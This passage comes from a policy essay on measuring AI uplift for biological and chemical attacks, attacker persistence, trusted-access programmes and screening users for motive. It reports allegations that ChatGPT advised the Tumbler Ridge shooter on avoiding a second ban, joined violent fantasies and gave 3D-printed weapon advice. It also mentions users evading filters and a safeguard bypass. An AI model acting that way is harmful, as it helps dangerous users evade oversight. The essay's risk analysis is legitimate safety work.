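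The researchers then compared the graders' estimates with the record of past plots. In START's database, 55% of 387 chemical plots ended with someone using the chemical. Technical graders gave the AI-assisted chemical plans only about an 11% chance of getting that far, and graders who specialised in terrorism and security gave them about 23%. The comparison isn't fair, because how hard an attack is depends partly on what the attacker wants from it. Past plotters could choose a method they thought they could manage, and only 11 of the 387 plots caused 100 or more casualties. In the trial, everyone planning a chemical attack had to aim for at least 100 casualties.

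### How long attackers would keep going

Righetti and the Forecasting Research Institute asked survey respondents how long people trying to make an epidemic weapon would persist. According to the typical answers, about 35% of those who put in at least a month would last three months, 15% six months and 5% a year. The respondents also estimated the chance that a science graduate would succeed after each period. The table applies their answers to 1,000 science graduates who put in at least a month, leaving out the 650 who would stop before three months.

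| How long they last | People | Chance of success | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 months | 200 | 0.8% | 1.6 |
| 6 to 12 months | 100 | 3.5% | 3.5 |
| A year or more | 50 | At least 7% | At least 3.5 |

The 150 most persistent people account for about four-fifths of the successes in the table. In Righetti's fuller calculation, 85% of the predicted success comes from people who work for at least six months, and 63% from those who work for at least a year.

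These are forecasts, and little data exists to check them. Attackers seemed more persistent in the past plots Righetti studied, with 37% to 64% lasting six months. But plots that people abandon early seldom become public, so those figures are probably too high. He also looked at dieters, gym members and people who make New Year's resolutions, as a rough check on how soon people give up. Zhang, whose taxonomy of attackers includes their time horizon, cites data on 272 American terrorism cases in which about half the plots took 95 days or less, though such plots are usually much simpler than making a virus.

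Righetti's own estimate, which combines several kinds of evidence, is that 32% of those who put in a month would last three months, 16% six months and 8% a year. On that curve, about half would last two months, whereas 84% of the volunteers in the laboratory trial attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions over eight weeks. So paid volunteers may be more persistent than a typical would-be attacker, at least for a while. However, 39 four-hour sessions total only 156 hours, or about a month of full-time work. The trial then ended for everyone, so it couldn't show what the few people willing to continue for a year might achieve.

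### Why a short trial can mislead in either direction

If low motivation reduced both groups' success rates by the same proportion, the ratio between those rates would still be right. But the ratio is misleading if AI helps persistent people more, or less, than it helps others.

Suppose that in a two-month trial, 6% of people with AI succeed and 2% of people without it do, so AI seems to triple the chance of success. If everyone carried on for a year, the figures might be 12% and 11%, because AI mostly saved time. The trial would then have greatly overstated how much AI helps someone who never gives up. Or the figures after a year might be 30% and 5%, because people took months to learn to use the AI well, and the trial would have understated how much it helps.

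A longer trial could plausibly find either more uplift from AI or less. Zhang and colleagues asked participants for their best answers at regular intervals. On most of the tests, the AI users' scores kept improving while the other group's barely changed, so a shorter study would have found less uplift. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice might gain little from AI at first but succeed after six months of learning to use it. In the laboratory trial, however, people with AI succeeded at one basic task about six days sooner on average, which suggests that part of the benefit was speed.

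If most attackers give up early, speeding up the work would let many more of them finish. Righetti estimates that cutting the time needed to make a virus from a year to six months would raise the share of attackers who last long enough from 8% to 16%. A trial that paid everyone to stay until they finished would not show this effect, because the groups with and without AI would both succeed in the end. Righetti concludes that to greatly increase the number of novices who succeed, AI would probably have to help people who would otherwise stop after three to six months.

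### Leaving motive to the risk model

Some would object that a trial should measure only capability and leave motive to the risk model. Building guesses about attackers' psychology into trials would make them harder to compare, and a risk model such as Righetti's already has a separate term for how many people would try.

An uplift trial has no good way to show whether a grievance makes someone more likely to attempt an attack, and it doesn't need to. Persistence is harder to leave out, because a person's chance of making a virus depends on how long they work at it. A trial that reports one success rate has measured ability only at the level of effort that its pay and timetable produced.

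A risk modeller could also count quitting twice by lowering a trial's success rate because many attackers give up. The main analysis by Hong and colleagues already treated the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as not having completed the work. On one basic task, 69% of the whole AI group and 55% of the whole comparison group succeeded. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% and 63% did. Excluding everyone else raised both success rates but hardly changed the ratio between them.

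Developers planning for the worst case can't ignore persistence, because the worst-case attacker works for a year or more, while trial participants stop when the sessions end. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices who wanted to make biological weapons. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

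Trials could sensibly report how success changes with time spent on the task, leaving risk models to estimate how many attackers would keep trying for that long. If grievance makes people more persistent, the risk model would then show a higher success rate and perhaps a higher attempt rate.

### Better trials

The easiest improvement is for researchers to specify in advance which attacker they mean. Zhang compares this to the analysis plans that medical researchers publish before a trial, which make it harder to reinterpret the results afterwards. Researchers should state how long the attacker would keep trying and how many failures he would tolerate. They should do the same for automated tests, because giving a model 100 tries represents a more patient user than giving it five. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed also suggested asking experts, before a study starts, how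 well its tasks represent real-world tasks.

Longer trials would show more directly what persistent people can do, and Hong and colleagues suggest them for future studies. But they are expensive, and the longer a trial lasts, the more chances participants assigned to work without AI have to gain access to it. The AI may also change during a trial, as it did when two new models came out during the eight-week laboratory trial. The results of a year-long trial would mostly describe models that people had stopped using.

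Researchers could also randomly offer half of each group a large bonus for success, then check whether AI helps people more or less when they have a reason to work hard. A bonus can't reproduce an attacker's motive, but it could show whether effort changes the results enough to matter. It would also tempt people without AI to cheat, as Paskov and colleagues point out. Even without a large bonus, four of the 76 people without AI in the laboratory trial admitted using it occasionally. A trial with only nine full successes is also far too small to compare success rates across four groups, so researchers would have to compare how far people got.

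Many trials could report results by persistence without recruiting more participants, because they already record attendance, working time and conversations with the AI. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers publish the scores of people alone, AI alone and the two together, with margins of error. Developers could also publish the share of each group that had succeeded by the end of each week, counting everyone who started. Comparing only the people who stayed to the end is more likely to mislead, because AI may affect who stays. In the laboratory trial, people with AI became less convinced over the weeks that it was helping them, and some might have quit for that reason in a longer trial.

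*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that trials should aim to describe in detail how people work with AI, not to run a statistical test. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release still needs a comparison between groups. But notes on when people got stuck, and why they gave up or carried on, would help researchers judge whether a more determined person would have succeeded.

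## Whether access to AI should depend on signs of motive

A developer that considers a model too dangerous for everyone can still offer it to some people. To decide whom to trust, it could look at four things:

- identity, or who the user is
- professional role, such as a job at a vaccine laboratory
- conduct on the system, or what the user asks the model to do
- background traits, such as poverty, nationality or resentment

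A virologist who wants help growing a dangerous virus might have a passport, a job at a public health institute, and a two-year record of ordinary virology questions. She might also be deep in debt and furious with her director. The leading developers' published rules cover her passport, job and questions. They don't mention debt or anger, although the developers expect some employers to run background checks.

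### What the developers check

Under trusted access, a developer opens a restricted AI capability only to people whose identity or role it has checked. For example, security professionals can apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* for models with looser limits on hacking-related work. The program has had three tiers since October 2026.

| Tier | Who can apply | What they need | Maximum users |
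|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business check, description of their security work | No default limit |
| Red Team | Organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission | Also evidence of this work, and background checks on staff | 75 |
| Specialized | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | Also authority to test those systems, and a review involving the US government | 25 |

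Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. For the upper tiers, the organisation itself confirms that it does background checks, but the requirements don't specify what the checks should look for. The only rule directly about motive, which applies to every tier, prohibits "any request with stated malicious intent". An attacker can get round it by not stating their intent.

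PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI's equivalent program began in February 2026 with automated identity checks. The program is now called Daybreak Access. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that individual members must pass a government ID check and, since 1 September, must also have a passkey stored on a physical device. The passkey makes a trusted account harder to steal, but it gives no information about what the owner wants.

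For biology, OpenAI deals with organisations. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove their identity and affiliation and to have a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. It also covers the institution's controls on insiders, including background checks "where appropriate" and a named person who watches for insider threats. OpenAI thus leaves any judgement about a scientist's motives to her employer.

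Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The public can use Fable, but only vetted security and life science organisations can use Mythos. By default, Anthropic keeps these organisations' data for 30 days so that it can look for misuse.

Automated filters assess ordinary users' requests by their content, regardless of who sends them. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. In August 2026 it retrained the filter, which cut biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Anthropic acknowledges that the filter will keep blocking some harmless requests, and that skilled attackers can disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

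Companies also ban users for what they do. The Tom's Guide article *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes a group who got around geographic restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. Anthropic didn't know whether they wanted to make a weapon. Evading the restrictions is weak evidence that they did, because anyone in an excluded country has to do this to use Claude. Hiding the purpose is more suspicious, although a company might do that to protect a trade secret.

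### How much a role check can do

A rule based on professional role can prevent a lot of harm without anyone learning a user's motives. In Righetti's AI scenario, the chance of a deliberate epidemic rises from about 0.17% a year to 1.38% when everyone can use the model. If only people with biology doctorates could use it, and everyone else's abilities and attempt rates stayed as they are today, the chance would be about 0.29% on his central estimates. The rule would therefore prevent 90% of the increase.

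That calculation assumes nobody lies about their qualifications, borrows an account or finds an equally good model elsewhere. It works because most of the added risk in the scenario comes from people who lack the skills today, and a qualification is a reasonable sign of who already has them.

A role check does not screen out insiders, though. Bruce Ivins, the army scientist whom the US government blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, could have proved his identity, his employer and a legitimate reason to study anthrax. To stop someone like him, a developer or employer would have to notice something other than his role.

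### The arithmetic of screening

Suppose a developer built a test for murderous intent and ran it on a billion users, of whom 1,000 wanted to carry out a mass attack. If the test caught 90% of these attackers and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, it would flag 900 attackers and about 10 million people who had no such plan, or about one attacker for every 11,000 people flagged.

If staff spent ten minutes on each case, checking them all would take about 1,000 people working full-time for a year. A large company could afford that, but ten minutes is rarely enough to find out what a stranger intends. If the reviewers wrongly referred 1% of the harmless people to the police, that would be 100,000 people.

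The next table applies the same imaginary test to smaller groups. All the numbers of attackers are made up.

| Group | Attackers in it | Attackers caught | False alarms | Chance that a flagged person is an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A billion AI users | 1,000 | 900 | 10 million | 1 in 11,000 |
| 5,000 applicants for biology tools, as dangerous as other users | 0.005 | 0.0045 | 50 | 1 in 11,000 |
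| 5,000 applicants, one of them an attacker | 1 | 0.9 | 50 | 1 in 57 |
| 1,000 released terrorist prisoners, 30 of whom will attack again | 30 | 27 | 10 | 3 in 4 |

If applicants for biology tools are no more dangerous than other users, a flagged applicant is just as unlikely to be an attacker as a flagged user in a larger pool, and the developer would have to screen more than 200 such pools to catch one attacker. But 50 false alarms are few enough for someone to telephone each flagged applicant's institution and ask about the research. A mistaken flag would also only delay the applicant's access, which is less harmful than a visit from the police.

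The test becomes more accurate only if attackers are more common in the pool, and nobody has data on whether they are. They might be more common, because a restricted biology tool is more attractive than a general chatbot to someone who wants to make a virus, or rarer, because applicants have to give a company their name, employer and plans.

The false-alarm rate matters much more than the share of attackers a test catches. Grievance would be a poor test. Suppose 86% of attackers had a grievance, the share that Corner and Taylor found among violent offenders, and so did a fifth of everyone else. A rule against aggrieved users would catch 860 of the 1,000 attackers but also flag 200 million other people. Suppose instead that only 30% of attackers typed a specific plan to kill people, and that one in 100,000 harmless users typed something similar for a novel or a joke. A rule against such plans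 would catch 300 attackers and flag 10,000 other people, so about one in 34 people flagged would be an attacker.

### Professions that already assess motive

Police, prisons and clinicians use several checklists to assess violent extremists. The American psychologist J. Reid Meloy developed the TRAP-18, which has eight warning behaviours that tend to come shortly before an attack, such as telling a third party about it, and ten longer-term characteristics. The VERA-2R covers beliefs, intentions, capability and personal history, and things that might protect someone from turning violent. Psychologists in the prison service of England and Wales designed the 22-factor ERG22+ for people convicted of terrorist offences. All three checklists include a sense of grievance or injustice.

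Assessors use the items to organise what they know about a person, rather than adding them up and applying a cutoff. This helps them decide what to do next, such as whether to offer treatment or watch the person more closely. The approach is sensible for people already in prison or under investigation, because attackers are far more common among them than in the general public.

No one knows how often these checklists would raise a false alarm among ordinary people, because hardly anyone has tested them as forecasts. The hypothetical test with a 1% error rate is therefore almost certainly better than anything a developer could build from them today. An assessor may also have police files, interviews and relatives' accounts, whereas an AI company mostly has what the user typed.

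The closest parallel to trusted access is the screening of laboratory staff. In October 2001, weeks after the first anthrax letters, Congress barred several groups from possessing the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, which US law calls select agents. The barred groups include people convicted of serious crimes, unlawful drug users, people committed to a mental institution, and most citizens of countries the US lists as sponsors of terrorism. A 2002 law added an FBI check against criminal, immigration and other records. Ivins had no conviction and no court had committed him, so these restrictions wouldn't have excluded him in 2001.

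In 2009, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended against a national programme to assess whether scientists were reliable, because there was little evidence that such assessments worked. Since 2013, the government has nevertheless required laboratories that hold the highest-risk agents, including anthrax, to assess each worker's suitability before granting access and to keep assessing it afterwards. The laboratories must also give staff a way to report concerns about themselves or their colleagues.

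It is hard to tell whether screening works. No attack like the anthrax letters is known to have happened since, but such attacks were already extremely rare. Even with no screening, if one happened every 25 years on average, there would be a 37% chance of going 25 years without an attack.

One advantage of continuous assessment over a questionnaire is that colleagues may notice when someone changes. OpenAI can't watch a scientist at work, so its decision to rely on institutions for this makes sense. But the institution has to act on what colleagues notice, and Ivins's institution did not.

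Screening can also make people hide the signs that assessors look for, as Ivins did with his mental illness. If a depressed scientist expects to lose her access to pathogens, or to an AI model, she has a reason to avoid seeing a doctor. A rule that penalised users for telling a chatbot about their anger would similarly give them a reason to hide it.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Threats and plans differ from background traits because they are things a user has done on the system. In February 2026, an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five pupils at the town's secondary school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent content. It considered telling the police but decided the chats didn't show credible or imminent planning.

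The attacker later opened another account. According to a magazine investigation described in MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026), ChatGPT gave tips on avoiding a second ban. In *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter*, Follman (2026), the journalist behind the investigation, quotes the chatbot as writing, "You can still be twisted." *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) includes allegations that the chatbot also gave advice on 3D-printed weapon accessories and joined in violent fantasies.

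These claims about the chats are less certain than the ban. paNOW's *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) points out that the investigation doesn't disclose its sources. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia has sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the company flagged the attacker's conversations and failed to warn the police. No court has ruled on these allegations.

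Even on the undisputed facts, the ban achieved little, because the owner of the account that had worried OpenAI's staff was free to open another. An identity check would have made the ban harder to evade, which is a better reason for checking identity than trying to learn a user's motive. But the attacker could still have switched to another company's chatbot. To prevent that, companies would have to share lists of banned users, and someone banned by mistake might then lose access to most of the leading models at once.

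Whether OpenAI should have called the police is a harder question than it looks in hindsight. It depends on how many other people OpenAI had banned for similar chats and what they did next. If one in 34 went on to attack someone, OpenAI should have reported them all. If it was one in 10,000, reporting them all would have sent the police to 9,999 people who were never going to hurt anyone, some of them in the middle of a mental health crisis. OpenAI can count the bans, and police forces could help it find out what happened afterward.

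A company also has milder options than banning a user or calling the police. Staff can read the whole conversation, ask the user to prove their identity before opening a new account, or put them in touch with a crisis service. These steps do much less harm to an innocent person, so a company can reasonably take them on weaker evidence.

### Rules based on nationality

Nationality is the one background trait that a government has recently used to decide who may use a leading AI model. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company complied by cutting off all its customers, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable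 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies to consider whether they needed controls to establish users' nationality.

The government gave no detailed reason in its letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that the flaw was minor. If that was the concern, nationality was barely relevant, because an American could use the same method. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to a company post that the programmer Willison (2026) quoted.

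A nationality rule makes more sense against foreign governments' weapons programmes than against people with a private motive. US intelligence agencies believe that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes, and a scientist who works for one may need no personal grievance. But such a state can use false identities, as North Korea does to get its citizens remote jobs. And the rule would not have stopped Ivins or the bombers in Las Vegas and Palm Springs, who were all American.

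### Who pays for the mistakes

Users already give up some privacy when they verify their identity. Depending on the method, Anthropic may keep a scan of a user's ID, a photo or video, and a template of their face, according to Techzine. Screening for motive would invade privacy far more, because a company would have to search people's private conversations for signs of anger or buy data about their debts. Many people talk to chatbots about their health and marriages, and most of those who sound desperate are not dangerous.

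Some traits that distinguish attackers would be unfair to use in deciding who gets access. Clemmow and colleagues found that lone-actor terrorists were more likely than the public to have experienced prejudice or injustice. A developer that acted on this finding would refuse people access because others had mistreated them. A filter for resentment would probably also flag members of persecuted minorities more often than other users, since they have more to resent.

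Refusing poor people access to AI would be unfair and poorly targeted. Poverty has only a weak link with political violence, and most of the CBRN offenders in START's database whose schooling is known had been to university. The rule would mostly exclude people who already get the least from AI. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

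Role checks can exclude some of the same people by accident. Hundreds of millions of people have no official proof of identity, and Forrester, in *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, expected OpenAI to accept photo ID only from permitted countries. A small security firm applying for Anthropic's Red Team tier may need two testers with professional certificates, which cost a larger share of a salary in Nairobi than in London. When OpenAI launched its restricted life sciences model in April 2026, only organisations in the United States could apply. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), it opened applications to eligible organisations worldwide in September.

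The loss could be serious in biology. A Nigerian laboratory that studies Lassa fever, a deadly virus common in West Africa, needs the kind of help that the filters block, and may find it harder to document its security than a large American drug company does. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for legitimate researchers.

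Developers can reduce this burden without dropping the checks. In August 2026, Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists around the world. The head of a laboratory at a university or non-profit institute verifies their role and then adds the rest of the team, so a junior researcher needs only a supervisor to vouch for them. But biologists on these plans still can't use the most capable models for professional work. Access schemes could accept the same kind of vouching from universities and health ministries in poor countries.

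Another objection is that excluding people creates grievances. A rejected applicant might become more open to radical groups, as people did after experimenters snubbed them, or get angry at an automated decision that nobody seems responsible for. Anthropic lets people reapply after seven days, but both companies can withdraw access at their sole discretion.

The effect on violence is probably small, though. In the example with a billion users, the test wrongly flagged about 10 million people. One in 11,000 of those people would have to become an attacker to cancel out the 900 attackers the test caught, which is 90 times the original rate. A short-lived snub in a laboratory is poor evidence for an effect that large. However, the test only stops the attackers it catches from using a model, and they might attack anyway, so far fewer new attackers could cancel out the benefit. The better argument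 against wrongly excluding 10 million people is that it harms them, even if none of them turns violent.

A developer can take that harm seriously by giving reasons for a refusal and letting someone outside the company review it. This is easier when the refusal is based on a missing document or a particular request, because an applicant can supply the document or explain the request but can't easily prove that she isn't resentful.

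### Models that anyone can download

All these rules fail once someone publishes an equally capable model for anyone to download, because users can remove its filters. Zhang cites estimates that downloadable models trail the best restricted ones by six months to a year.

Access rules therefore reduce risk for a limited time. In one version of Righetti's scenario, restricting the model to people with biology doctorates lowered the annual chance of an epidemic by about 1.1 percentage points. If a downloadable model caught up after six months, the rule would have prevented about half a percentage point of risk. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, that is roughly 13,500 deaths prevented on average, or about 450 if all his attempt rates are thirty times too high. Governments and laboratories could also use the extra months to prepare, for example by improving DNA order screening.

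### Reducing grievance at its source

If a programme meant fewer people wanted to attack, it would also reduce the risk from downloadable models, which an access rule would not. It wouldn't need to identify attackers, so it would raise no false alarms.

Reducing resentment would probably have a modest effect on attacks. In the invented country of ten million adults, a million resentful people carry out 10 of the 28 attacks in a year. If resentment causes the difference in attack rates, making all of them as content as everyone else would reduce the total to 20, and halving the number of resentful people would prevent four attacks. That reduction would be worthwhile, but no government knows how to halve deep resentment, and most attackers in the example were never resentful.

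Jobs have reduced violence among young people in Chicago and former fighters in Liberia, which is some of the best evidence that prevention can work. These results concern street crime and armed groups, not people who want to start an epidemic. A government has better reasons to create jobs than the hope of preventing a biological attack.

Help for particular people could be more efficient. When a scientist's programme is about to close, the laboratory could give them some warning, a fair hearing and help finding other work. A chatbot could offer someone who keeps returning to violent fantasies a conversation with a counsellor. Neither is certain to succeed, and officials had referred the Southport attacker to a prevention programme three times before the attack. But developers could test the chatbot's offer by randomly varying the kind of help it includes, then comparing how many people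 accept it and how many are still writing about violence months later.
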